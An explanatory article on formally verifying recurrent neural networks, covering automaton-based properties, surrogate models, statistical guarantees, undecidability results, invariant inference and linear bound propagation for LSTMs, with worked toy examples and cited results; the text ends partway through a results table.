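# Formal verification of recurrent neural networks with surrogate models and probabilistic violation bounds

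## Recurrent networks, properties of sequences and what verification asks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. Formal verification is the attempt to prove or disprove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. For RNNs, the goal is to determine whether a trained network breaks a given rule about sequences on any input of any length.

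RNNs dominated sequence modelling for two decades (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024, *Were RNNs All We Needed?*). Transformers, which relate all positions of a sequence to one another instead of reading them in order, displaced them after 2017. The computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the sequence length, which has revived interest in recurrent designs. RNNs also remain common in reinforcement learning (training by reward), where an agent that sees only part of its surroundings needs a record of what it saw before. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, list autonomous driving, intrusion detection and malware detection among the uses of RNNs. They note that accuracy on a test set gives no provable guarantee about what such a network will do.

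Correctness is hard to define for a neural network. As Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks*, nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and such a definition would probably make the network unnecessary. Narrower requirements are easier to state, for example that a small change to the input must not change the network's decision. For an RNN, these requirements apply to sequences, and stating them precisely takes a little notation.

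### The network and its hidden state

The simplest RNN keeps its memory in a vector of numbers, the hidden state. At step t it combines the current input x_t with the previous hidden state h_(t−1):

h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1) + b)

Here W_x and W_h are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants (the bias), and σ is a fixed non-linear function that acts on each entry separately. A final layer turns the hidden state into an output, y_t = W_y h_t + b_y. Training sets the weights and biases, and the network uses the same ones at every step, so one small set of numbers determines its behaviour on sequences of any length.

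Practical networks often replace this update with a more elaborate cell, because plain RNNs have trouble learning connections between distant items. A long short-term memory (LSTM) cell adds a second vector, the cell state, and three gates that control how much of the old cell state to discard, how much new content to add and how much to pass on as the hidden state. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has only the hidden state and two gates. One gate sets the mix of old state and new content, and the other controls how much of the old state is used to compute the new content. Both cells still compute each state from the current input and the previous state, and the definitions below require only this.

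### From a network to a language

Many methods in this field assume that the inputs come from a finite alphabet Σ, a fixed set of symbols called letters. A letter might stand for an English word, a type of log message or a command to a machine. The network receives each letter as a vector, usually a one-hot encoding, which has a 1 in the position reserved for that letter and 0 everywhere else. A word is a finite sequence of letters, including the empty word, which has none.

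Suppose further that the network gives a yes/no answer. It reads the whole word, computes one number from the last hidden state, and accepts if that number reaches a threshold. The set of words it accepts is its language, L(R). Bollig gives the example of a spam filter. The input word is an email, its letters are the email's words, the output is a probability of spam, and the language is the set of emails that the filter catches. A lower threshold catches more spam but also more legitimate mail. Changing the threshold changes the language, so verification applies to the network together with its threshold.

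A toy network will serve as the running example. Its alphabet has two letters, o and c, which one can think of as the commands "open" and "close", and it accepts exactly the words with an even number of o. Two hidden units, u and v, are enough to build it. Let x be 1 when the current letter is o and 0 when it is c, and let ReLU(z) stand for the larger of z and 0. Both units start at 0, and each step computes

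u_t = ReLU(x_t + u_(t−1) − 2v_(t−1))

v_t = ReLU(x_t + u_(t−1) − 2v_(t−1) − 1)

The output is y = 1 − u + 2v, and the network accepts if y is at least ½. On the word "oo" the hidden state (u, v) goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The output after the first letter is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the network rejects "o". The output after the second is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so it accepts "oo". This network is easy to understand because it can reach only three hidden states. A trained network is harder to understand because its hidden state may have hundreds of entries and may take new values for as long as the input continues.

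### Writing the property as an automaton

The requirement must be stated just as exactly, usually as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has a finite set of states, including one starting state and some accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and letter. It accepts a word if reading the word from the starting state ends in an accepting state. The language L(A) of a DFA A is the set of words it accepts, and a language is called regular if some DFA recognises it. Engineers seldom draw DFAs by hand because standard procedures can produce them from regular expressions and formulas of temporal logic (a notation for statements such as "every request eventually receives an answer").

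In the running example the property is "never two o in a row". Three states express it:

- *Clear*, the starting state: the word so far contains no "oo" and does not end in o. The letter c leaves the automaton in *clear*; the letter o moves it to *warned*.
- *Warned*: the word contains no "oo" but its last letter was o. The letter c leads back to *clear*; another o leads to *broken*.
- *Broken*: two o have occurred in a row. Every further letter leaves the automaton here.

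*Clear* and *warned* are accepting states, and *broken* is not. The automaton moves from *clear* to *warned* to *broken* on "oo", so it rejects the word. The toy network accepts it, so "oo" is a violation, meaning a sequence that the network accepts and the property forbids. It is the shortest violation because no shorter word contains two o's.

One might expect "the network satisfies the property" to mean that the two languages are equal. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, consider that reading and set it aside. Equality would force the network's language to be regular, which they expect to be rare in practice, since RNNs can in general recognise languages that no finite automaton can. It would also demand a complete description of the right answers, and that is usually what the builders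 of a network lack. The definition they adopt is inclusion:

L(R) ⊆ L(A)

Every word that the network accepts must be one that the property allows. Four words show how this works out for the toy network.

| Word | Network | Property | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | rejects | allows | no |
| oco | accepts | allows | no |
| oo | accepts | forbids | yes |
| ooo | rejects | forbids | no |

As the row for "o" illustrates, inclusion does not require the network to accept any word, so a network that rejected every word would satisfy every property of this form. A requirement that the network accept certain words must be stated as a separate inclusion.

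### False positives, false negatives and small edits

Khmelnitsky and colleagues reduce three common questions to inclusion. One is whether the network gives false positives. An automaton N describes words that the network must never accept, and L(R) must lie inside the complement of L(N), the set of all words outside L(N). The complement is easy to build, because it only requires swapping the accepting and rejecting states of N.

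Their example is a network meant to recognise valid XML, a text format in which opening and closing tags must nest properly. Valid XML is not a regular language, so no DFA can fully specify it, but a DFA can check that every opening tag is later followed by a closing tag of the same name. A document that opens "book", opens and closes "author", then opens "author" again and closes only "book" fails this check. A document that opens "author" twice and closes it once passes, although it is also invalid XML. Verification against this automaton can therefore expose one kind of false positive but misses others, as is usual with partial specifications.

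Checking for false negatives reverses the inclusion. If an automaton P describes words that the network must accept, the requirement is L(P) ⊆ L(R). Equivalently, every word the network rejects must lie outside L(P), so a procedure built for the original form still works if we invert the network's answers and complement P. If the designers of the toy network also wanted it to accept the single letter "o", this check would report "o" as a false negative.

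A network is robust if slight changes to a word do not alter its verdict, where "slight" is defined by a distance between words. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two words of equal length differ, and the Levenshtein or edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other. For both distances, the set of all words within distance r of some member of a regular set is also regular, so a DFA can describe this neighbourhood. If the network accepts the original words, robustness means that the whole neighbourhood lies inside L(R), which is the false-negative check with the neighbourhood as P. If the network rejects them, the whole neighbourhood must lie outside L(R), which is the false-positive check.

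The toy network does badly on robustness. It accepts "cc", which contains no o. Of the seven other words within one edit of "cc", it accepts "c" and "ccc" but rejects "oc", "co", "occ", "coc" and "cco". Any network that computes parity must behave this way, so the weights are not at fault, and whether it makes sense to require robustness depends on the task.

Inputs made of real numbers, such as sensor readings, need a different definition of robustness. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) formally states the usual one. The definition fixes a number of steps T and lets each input vary within a small box around its nominal value. The network is robust if its output after T steps stays on the right side of zero for every such variation. This definition involves no alphabet or automaton, and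 it covers only T steps.

### Testing, proof and statistical guarantees

Testing means running the network on some words and checking its answers against the property. A violation found this way is conclusive, since anyone can rerun the network on that word. Finding no violation is much weaker evidence. For example, the toy network satisfies the property on "o", "c", "oc", "co" and "oco", but this doesn't guarantee that it does so on any other word.

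A sound method declares a property satisfied only if the network satisfies it for every input in the scope of the claim. To prove this, the method must reason about whole sets of inputs or hidden states at once. For example, *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) infers invariants, conditions that hold at every step, to turn the recurrent problem into simpler non-recurrent ones. A sound method may still fail to reach an answer. Many sound methods replace the set of reachable hidden states with a larger, simpler set. If the larger set contains a state that violates the property, the method cannot tell whether the network ever reaches that state, and it may raise a false alarm or give up. No fully general procedure exists, because even the question of whether an RNN accepts any word is undecidable.

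A statistical guarantee lies between the two. It comes from random sampling and has two parameters, a tolerated error probability ε and a tolerated probability δ that the guarantee itself fails. In the form most relevant here, the probability that a randomly drawn word is a violation is below ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. Khmelnitsky and colleagues, who write γ for δ, set both parameters to 0.0005 in their main comparison of algorithms. A verdict of "satisfied" at that setting still allows violations in less than one in 2,000 of the words drawn. The guarantee also depends on how the words are drawn. Their default method picks letters uniformly at random and stops with a fixed probability at each step, so the words may not resemble the sequences the network receives in use. Marzari and Marchesini use the same two parameters to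 estimate the share of violating cases instead of only bounding it.

### What the verifier may look at

Methods also differ in the access they need. White-box methods use the network's weights and structure, while black-box methods use only its outputs on chosen inputs. Running the network on a single word is called a membership query because the output shows whether the word belongs to L(R).

Sometimes a verifier has only black-box access to a network, as in the settings Mayr and colleagues consider, where privacy or security rules keep its weights, structure or code secret. Black-box access is also convenient because a membership query is the same operation on a plain RNN, an LSTM or a GRU, whereas white-box tools are often tailored to particular classes of network.

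Queries alone cannot prove that a network satisfies a property on words of unlimited length. After any finite number of queries, there is another network that gives the same answers on every word tried but violates the property on a longer one. A black-box method can therefore prove a violation by producing a word that breaks the property, but it can offer at best a statistical guarantee that the property holds.

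### Surrogate models

The network is much harder to analyse than the property automaton A, which has only a handful of states. A surrogate model H is a simpler model, usually a DFA, that is learned from the network and analysed in its place. When H is an automaton, checking whether L(H) ⊆ L(A) is a routine use of model checking, the standard technique for deciding whether a finite-state system meets its specification.

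For the toy network, a surrogate with two states, *even* and *odd*, captures the language exactly. To check it, we run the surrogate and the property automaton on the same letters and track the pair of states. The surrogate has two states and the property automaton has three, so there are six possible pairs. The search begins at (*even*, *clear*). The letter o leads to (*odd*, *warned*), and another o leads to (*even*, *broken*). In that pair the surrogate accepts and the property automaton rejects, so "oo" is a violation. If the search had visited every reachable pair without finding such a combination, it would have proved the property for words of every length, because longer words only revisit the same pairs.

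Model checking the surrogate settles the question only for the surrogate. A learned automaton need not agree with the network, and since RNNs can go beyond regular languages, often no DFA agrees with it completely. Suppose the learner had stopped early with a one-state automaton that accepts everything. Model checking might then return "ooo", which the property forbids but the network rejects. One membership query exposes this spurious violation. An error in the other direction is harder to catch. An automaton that accepts only words made of c satisfies the property, even though the network still accepts "oo". A membership query reveals that gap only if someone happens to pick the right word. A "satisfied" result for the surrogate therefore applies to the network only to the extent that there is evidence that the network's language L(R) contains little or nothing outside the surrogate's language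 L(H).

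## Why recurrence makes verification harder

### The feedforward baseline

A feedforward network passes one fixed-size input through a fixed number of layers. Verifying it usually means solving a reachability problem: given linear constraints that describe the allowed inputs and the bad outputs, decide whether some allowed input produces a bad output. For networks built from ReLU units, this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but no known algorithm can always find one or rule one out in time polynomial in the network's size.

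A computer can always find the answer, however. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0. Once we fix which of these each unit does, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can answer the question in polynomial time. A network with n ReLU units has at most 2^n such combinations, so trying them all is slow but always finishes. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the original NP-completeness proof and showed that the hardness comes from the number of ReLU units. All known algorithms scale poorly to large networks, according to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

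The problem is hard because a network can encode logic puzzles. Bollig gives a reduction from 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause, such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", comes out true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

equals 1 if this clause is true and 0 if it is false. The sum over k clauses is k only if all of them are true. Linear constraints cannot restrict the inputs to 0 and 1 directly, so further units compute ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½ for each input x, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. An input that makes all these extra outputs 0 and the sum k is a solution to the puzzle.

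Trying all combinations works for ReLU because it consists of two straight pieces. LSTM and GRU cells use the curved sigmoid and tanh functions, and verifying even a feedforward network with these functions may be undecidable. Bollig shows that verification against a rich specification language, with a set of activation functions that includes these two, is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem. The problem is whether an algorithm exists that can decide statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function, and it was still open when Bollig wrote in April 2026. Allowing a small tolerance avoids this difficulty. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove that the reachability problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and other common functions if the verifier may answer either way on near misses.

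### Inputs without a length limit

An RNN that reads T items performs the same computation as a feedforward network made of T copies of its update, each passing its hidden state to the next. For a fixed T, a verifier can therefore unroll the RNN and treat it as a feedforward network. But a proof for 50 copies does not cover inputs of 51 items, and no finite number of copies covers every length.

We can verify a finite automaton by testing every word up to a certain length. The two-state surrogate for the toy network and the three-state property automaton form six pairs of states, so if the surrogate violates the property, it does so on some word of at most five letters. Testing the 63 words of that length or less is therefore enough to verify the surrogate. To do the same for an RNN, we would need a similar limit on the number of hidden states it can reach.

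Bournez and colleagues worked out how the difficulty of verification grows with the number of steps. They studied a ReLU network whose only input at each step is its previous output, so only its starting state can vary. Each layer has at most four neurons. The question is whether the state enters a given region within T steps.

- If the problem states T in unary, as a row of T strokes, the question is NP-complete. The description is then as long as the run itself.
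- If it states T in binary, twenty digits are enough to ask about a million steps, and the question becomes NEXP-complete. Problems in this class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.
- With no limit on T the question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

Keeping the network narrow therefore does not make verification tractable.

### How a hidden state can run a program

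The undecidability stems from a result by Siegelmann and Sontag, who showed in the 1990s that an RNN with exact arithmetic can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite control unit and an unlimited tape of symbols. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) recount in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that one architecture with 886 hidden units can simulate any Turing machine, at one machine step per time step.

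The hidden state has a fixed number of entries, so an unlimited tape has to fit into single numbers. Bournez and colleagues describe an encoding that does this. It writes the tape as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape "1, 0" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Any number s whose first digit is 1 lies between ¼ and ½, and any number whose first digit is 3 lies between ¾ and 1. Because of the gap between the two ranges, two ReLU units can read the first symbol:

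ReLU(4s − 2) − ReLU(4s − 3)

This is 0 for every s up to ½ and 1 for every s from ¾ upward. To remove the symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the digit: 4 × 13/16 − 3 = ¼, which encodes the remaining "0". To put a symbol back, it adds the digit and then divides by 4. Two such numbers, one for each side of the machine's reading head, hold the whole tape. Ordinary binary fractions would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number even though they stand for different tapes.

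Chen and colleagues use the simulation to prove that no algorithm can decide whether two RNNs are equivalent. Their networks are language models. After each symbol the network assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, including an end marker, and the probability of a string is the product of these predictions. The proof needs only one letter, a. Given any Turing machine M, one can build a network that runs M as it reads, with the letters serving only as clock ticks. The difference d between two of its units is 1 at the step at which M halts and 0 at every other step. The network gives score 0 to another a and score d to the end marker, which the standard softmax function converts into

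P(end) = e^d / (1 + e^d)

While d is 0, both continuations have probability ½, so a string of n letters has probability 1/2^(n+1). If M halts, the probability of the end marker jumps to about 0.73 at that step. A second, trivial network always gives both continuations probability ½. The two networks therefore agree on all strings exactly when M never halts. An algorithm for checking equivalence could then decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

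Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, replace the trivial network with a one-state probabilistic automaton that stops with probability ½ after every letter. By the same argument, no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU language model is equivalent to a given weighted automaton. No algorithm can compute a distance between the two either, since a distance of 0 would mean they are equivalent. Therefore, no exact test of agreement between a surrogate and a network can work for every network of this kind, even when the surrogate has a single state.

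Verification is undecidable in general, even though it only asks whether some word breaks a rule. Chen and colleagues show this with another network built from M. If M never halts, every string has a probability below 0.12, and if M halts, some string has a probability of at least 0.25. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether any string exceeds a threshold, even if it is allowed to err on everything between 0.12 and 0.25. Marzouk and de la Higuera conclude that no algorithm can decide whether a language model gives any word accepted by a chosen DFA a probability above a threshold, which is the check for false positives applied to language models.

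For networks with a yes/no answer, Bollig proves undecidability using probabilistic automata, which are finite-state machines that move between states at random. The RNN's hidden state stores the probability of being in each state of the automaton. The construction first splits these states so that only one letter leads into each. When the network reads a letter, a term of −1 pushes the entries for states reached by other letters to zero or below, and ReLU sets them to 0. The automaton has finitely many states, but the vector of probabilities can take infinitely many values. No algorithm can decide whether some word is accepted with at least a given probability, so none can decide whether L(R) is empty. If a property forbids every word, inclusion holds exactly when L(R) is empty, so inclusion is undecidable as well.

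Two further results extend the claim. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that every non-trivial property of the function an RNN computes, including robustness, is undecidable. However, their "RNN machine" has jump and halt instructions and an unlimited supply of registers. It contains a general-purpose computer by definition, so the theorem has little bearing on networks with a fixed hidden state. The proof in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) is closer to practice. It uses an agent with a recurrent policy whose action becomes its next observation. Even in this minimal environment, no algorithm can decide whether the first entry of the action will ever exceed a given constant between 0 and 1.

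### What stays decidable

Despite these results, a search through all words in order of length will eventually find a violation if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no algorithm can calculate from the network and the property a length at which it could safely stop. If one could, testing all words up to that length would make the problem decidable.

Chen and colleagues show that the search does end when a language model is consistent, meaning that the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. To check whether such a model gives any string a probability above 0.1, one can go through the strings one by one and add up their probabilities. Once the total exceeds 0.9, no remaining string can have a probability above 0.1. Marzouk and de la Higuera use the same argument to decide whether a consistent network and a consistent probabilistic automaton ever assign a string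 probabilities that differ by more than a chosen amount.

Both procedures require the network to be consistent, and whether it is consistent is undecidable. Training does not ensure consistency. Chen and colleagues give an inconsistent two-layer network that training leaves unchanged because all its gradients are zero. The procedures may also run for an extremely long time, since no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of its most probable string. Finding the most probable string among those of polynomial length is NP-complete, about as hard as the feedforward problem.

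### Fixed precision and 2^2048 states

Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so they cannot hold the unlimited tape. The encoding above uses one base-4 digit, or two bits, per symbol, so a standard 32-bit floating-point number, which has 24 significant bits, can hold about a dozen symbols. Every shift of the tape also multiplies a number by 4, so Bournez and colleagues calculate that a rounding error ε made at one step grows to about 4^k ε after k steps. They believe that networks whose update never moves two states further apart avoid the hardest cases, but they do not prove it. These constructions do not show that a network trained on ordinary data behaves like a Turing machine.

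An RNN with fixed precision is in principle a finite-state machine. If its hidden state consists of 64 numbers of 32 bits each, or 2,048 bits in total, it can take at most 2^2048 values (about 3 × 10^616). We could treat each value as a state of a DFA, pair it with the states of the property automaton and search the pairs, as we did for the toy network. This search would decide the property for words of every length, but no computer could ever complete it for that many states.

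The figure is an upper limit, and a network may visit only a small fraction of those states. The toy network's hidden state is two 32-bit numbers, which allows 2^64 possible states, but the network visits only three. Nobody can tell just by reading a trained network's weights how many states it visits, or how many of those behave differently enough to need separate states in an automaton.

Low precision does not make verification easy either. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that comparing a network with a probabilistic automaton on strings up to a given length is NP-hard even when each weight and hidden value fits in two bits. For feedforward networks, rounding can make verification harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that the problem for fixed-point arithmetic ranges from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete, depending on the setting.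 PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and they are at least as hard as any problem in NP.

Verification of recurrent ReLU networks is thus undecidable only if both sequence length and numerical precision are unlimited. If either is limited, an algorithm exists, but it may still require too much computation to be practical.

### Errors that feed back

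The simplest enclosing set that a sound method can use is a box, defined by only a lowest and a highest value for each entry of the hidden state. In a recurrent network, the method computes each step's box from the previous box, so it also applies the update to any hidden states in the previous box that the network cannot reach.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Take a hidden state with two entries, a and b, and an update that rotates it by 45 degrees at each step, leaving out inputs and the non-linear function to keep the arithmetic plain:

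a_t = (a_(t−1) − b_(t−1)) / √2

b_t = (a_(t−1) + b_(t−1)) / √2

Both entries start between −1 and 1, so the possible states fill a square. Each step rotates the square by 45 degrees without changing its size. After one step the entries can reach √2, about 1.41, and after two steps the square covers its original position again. A verifier that uses boxes must enclose the tilted square in an upright one whose sides are √2 times as long. The corners of this box contain states that the network never reaches, but the verifier keeps only the box. At the next step it rotates the whole box and encloses the result in another box, whose sides are longer by another factor of √2.

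| Steps | Largest value the network can reach | Largest value in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 |

The requirement "a never exceeds 2" holds at every step, but the box method cannot confirm it from step 3 onward. After 20 steps, the box is about 1,000 times as wide as it was at the start.

A feedforward network with twenty such layers would lose as much precision, but its depth is fixed, whereas an RNN repeats the loss for as long as the input continues. Marzari and Marchesini likewise observe that over-approximation errors accumulate over long horizons. A verifier could avoid the loss in this example by storing the tilted square itself, but more precise shapes take more computation, especially once non-linear functions bend the set. Whether the box grows depends on the network too. If each step also shrank the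 state to 0.7 times its size, the box would change by a factor of 0.7 × 1.41, or about 0.99, and would slowly contract.

### Hidden states that no input produces

A box can also cause false alarms without growing. The toy network's three hidden states (u, v) are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and its output 1 − u + 2v is always 0 or 1. The smallest box around these states lets u range from 0 to 2 and v from 0 to 1. It contains the point (0, 1), where the output would be 3, and the point (2, 0), where it would be −1. A verifier that uses this box to check whether the output stays between 0 and 1 would therefore report a violation that no word can cause. The box includes these points because it bounds u and v separately and omits the fact that v is 1 exactly when u is 2. The condition 0 ≤ u − 2v ≤ 1 would exclude both points, and Jacoby and colleagues search for conditions of this kind when they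 infer invariants.

For a feedforward network, the user specifies the allowed inputs, so the verifier starts only from points the user wants covered. An RNN also has a hidden state, which the network computes from the inputs it has read. In reinforcement learning, the environment limits the possible hidden states further, because some sequences of observations never occur. Marzari and Marchesini consider an agent that has to avoid an obstacle. The agent may reach the same obstacle after many different histories, each of which leaves a different hidden state. The verifier should determine whether any history that can really happen makes the agent choose the action that leads to a collision. A box of hidden states also includes states that no history produces, so a violation found in the box may come from a state the agent can never be in.

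Random sampling from the box still inevitably produces infeasible hidden states, because the feasible ones form what Marzari and Marchesini describe as a complicated set of lower dimension than the space around it. An exact description of that set would solve the problem, but it is out of reach. A result of Bournez and colleagues implies that, with exact arithmetic and no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in general whether the state ever enters a given region. Even measuring what share of the hidden states leads to a violation is #P-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. Running the network and recording its hidden states instead yields only feasible ones, but it may miss states that arise only after rare histories.

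## Verifying from the weights: unrolling, invariants and bounds

A verifier with access to the weights can still prove properties of a recurrent network if it narrows the question. Most white-box methods limit the number of time steps, and most consider only inputs close to one given sequence.

### Unrolling to a fixed number of steps

The most direct method is to unroll the network into one copy per step and give the result to a feedforward verifier. Jacoby and colleagues credit it to Akintunde and colleagues, who used it in 2019 to verify agents with recurrent policies. Their own example is a network with one hidden unit, which starts at 0 and is also the output:

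h_t = ReLU(h_(t−1) + x_t)

Each input lies between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. Unrolling writes the five updates as five layers, from h_1 = ReLU(x_1) to h_5 = ReLU(h_4 + x_5), which gives an ordinary feedforward network with five inputs. A feedforward verifier will find that the output cannot reach 16, because each step adds at most 3 and the total never exceeds 15.

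Because unrolling is exact, it produces no false alarms and misses no violations up to the chosen horizon, provided that the feedforward verifier always returns an answer. However, the unrolled network grows with the number of steps. A layer with 8 hidden units becomes 160 ReLU units after 20 steps, with up to 2^160 combinations of active and inactive units, and real applications can involve hundreds of steps. Jacoby and colleagues conclude that unrolling suits only small networks and short sequences.

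### Bounding the memory with an invariant

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by keeping a single copy of the network and turning its memory into an extra input, m, which stands for the value h_(t−1) carried into step t. Another extra input, t, stands for the step number. Without further restrictions the verifier could choose any value for m, including values that the network never stores. The method therefore needs a bound on m that provably holds at every step, which is the invariant. For the example, the guess is

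m ≤ 3(t − 1)

The proof is by induction. At step 1 the memory and the bound are both 0. If the bound holds at step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for step t + 1. This argument involves only one update, so a feedforward verifier can check it automatically. In a second query, the verifier checks whether the single copy can output 16 or more when x is between −3 and 3, t is between 1 and 5, and m obeys the bound. The largest possible output is 12 + 3 = 15, so the property holds. Both queries use a network only one neuron larger than the original, however many steps the property covers.

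The guess has the form m ≤ α(t − 1), and a binary search looks for a suitable α. In the example, α = 2 fails the induction because an input of 3 raises the memory faster than the bound allows. With α = 4 the induction succeeds, but the bound is too weak to rule out an output of 16, since it allows outputs up to 16 + 3 = 19. Any α of at least 3 and below 3.25 works. The search is harder when several hidden units feed into one another, since loosening the bound on one unit can break the induction for another. Jacoby and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear programming solver, a general-purpose optimiser, to choose all of a layer's bounds together.

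The experiments used six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, with one or two recurrent layers of 2 to 8 units. Each query checked whether a network's answer stayed the same when every number in the input could change by up to 0.01. Testing each network on 25 inputs and horizons of 2 to 20 steps gave 2,850 queries. The method proved robustness in 1,919 of them (67%), with a median time of about 5 seconds. The other 931 were inconclusive, so the network might be vulnerable or the proof might need a better invariant. On a smaller network, the method answered a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

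It proved fewer properties at longer horizons. The bound α(t − 1) keeps growing with t, whereas the values in a trained network usually level off. A bound that does not grow would cover every length, and the toy parity network has one, 0 ≤ u − 2v ≤ 1. To prove this, let s = u − 2v, which starts at 0. Each step computes z = x + s, which lies between 0 and 2, and sets u to z and v to ReLU(z − 1). The new s is z if z is at most 1 and 2 − z otherwise, so it stays between 0 and 1. The output, 1 − s, therefore also stays between 0 and 1 on words of any length. The box in the previous section could not establish this. The template of Jacoby and colleagues could not either, because it bounds each unit separately and this invariant relates two units.

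### Propagating linear bounds

Linear bound propagation addresses the narrower problem of how far the items of one given sequence can be perturbed before the network's classification might change. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guaranteed bounds on this distance for plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs.

The idea is to enclose every non-linear function between two straight lines. ReLU causes no difficulty if the interval [l, u] of its input z lies entirely above or below zero, because it is linear there. If the interval crosses zero, a common choice of lines is

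uz / (u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For an interval from −1 to 1, the lines are z/2 and z/2 + ½. They are half a unit apart, and the verifier must allow for every value between them.

The one-unit network above shows how the bounds travel through time. Suppose it reads two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The upper line for the first step gives h_1 ≤ x_1/2 + ½. The second ReLU receives h_1 + x_2, which lies between −1 and 2, so its upper line gives h_2 ≤ ⅔(h_1 + x_2 + 1). Substituting the bound on h_1 into this expression gives

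h_2 ≤ x_1/3 + 2x_2/3 + 1

This is linear in the inputs, so its maximum is easy to find. It is 2, at x_1 = x_2 = 1. The two lower lines give h_2 ≥ x_1/3 + 2x_2/3, whose minimum is −1. The true range is 0 to 2, so the upper bound is exact and the lower bound is 1 too low. In larger networks, the verifier also starts at the output and substitutes backwards one step at a time, swapping the upper and lower lines where a weight is negative.

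Backward substitution avoids much of the growth that affects boxes. In the earlier example, the update rotated the hidden state by 45 degrees, and the box reached 1,024 after 20 steps although the true limit was 1. Backward substitution combines the 20 rotations before it bounds anything. Together they make two and a half turns, so a_20 = −a_0 and the bound is exactly 1. The method loses precision only at the non-linear functions.

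The verifier certifies an input if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other score. A binary search finds the largest radius (the maximum change allowed in each item) for which this check succeeds. Ko and colleagues compared these certified radii with the size of the changes an attack needed to alter the classification. The figures below are averages for a plain RNN with 32 hidden units that reads images of handwritten digits in slices. For these figures, the radius limits the change in each input number.

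| Steps | Certified radius | Radius of successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |

The smallest change that alters the classification lies between the two radii. Either a weak attack or a loose certificate can widen the gap between them, but its growth with length is what one would expect if the error of the straight lines accumulates. The calculation was also slow, taking a day on a server with 16 GPUs to produce 1,000 certificates for LSTMs with 14 steps.

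Ko and colleagues also certified a question classifier against small changes to the vector that represents a single word. The smallest certified radii tended to belong to words that matter to a human reader, such as "name" in a question about an entity. Replacing a word usually moves the vector much further than these radii, so the certificates may not cover any real edit to the text.

Other relaxations give similar certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a network can magnify a change in its input.

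### Tighter planes for LSTM gates

LSTMs are harder to bound than plain RNNs because their gates multiply two uncertain quantities. A typical product is σ(x) · tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid function. The product's graph is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible values for x and y, and the verifier encloses this surface between two planes. Ko and colleagues searched for these planes by gradient descent. Prover, a verifier published by Ryou and colleagues in 2021, used linear programming to find each plane separately, keeping it as close as possible to the surface at a set of sample points.

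Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, present DeepPrism, which chooses the two planes together. The planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a box-like solid with slanted ends, and a smaller solid gives a tighter approximation. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at the centre. DeepPrism minimises a weighted sum of this distance and a measure of how steeply the planes tilt. Both Prover and DeepPrism impose their constraints at sample points, so a plane could cut through the surface between those points. Prover therefore checks for intersections afterwards and shifts the plane if necessary. Without such a correction, the certificate would not be sound.

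The improvement was large on handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of inputs that each verifier certified for LSTMs with 32 hidden units per layer, when each input value could change by 0.012.

| Steps | Layers | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 2 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 3 | 25 | 59 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 53 |

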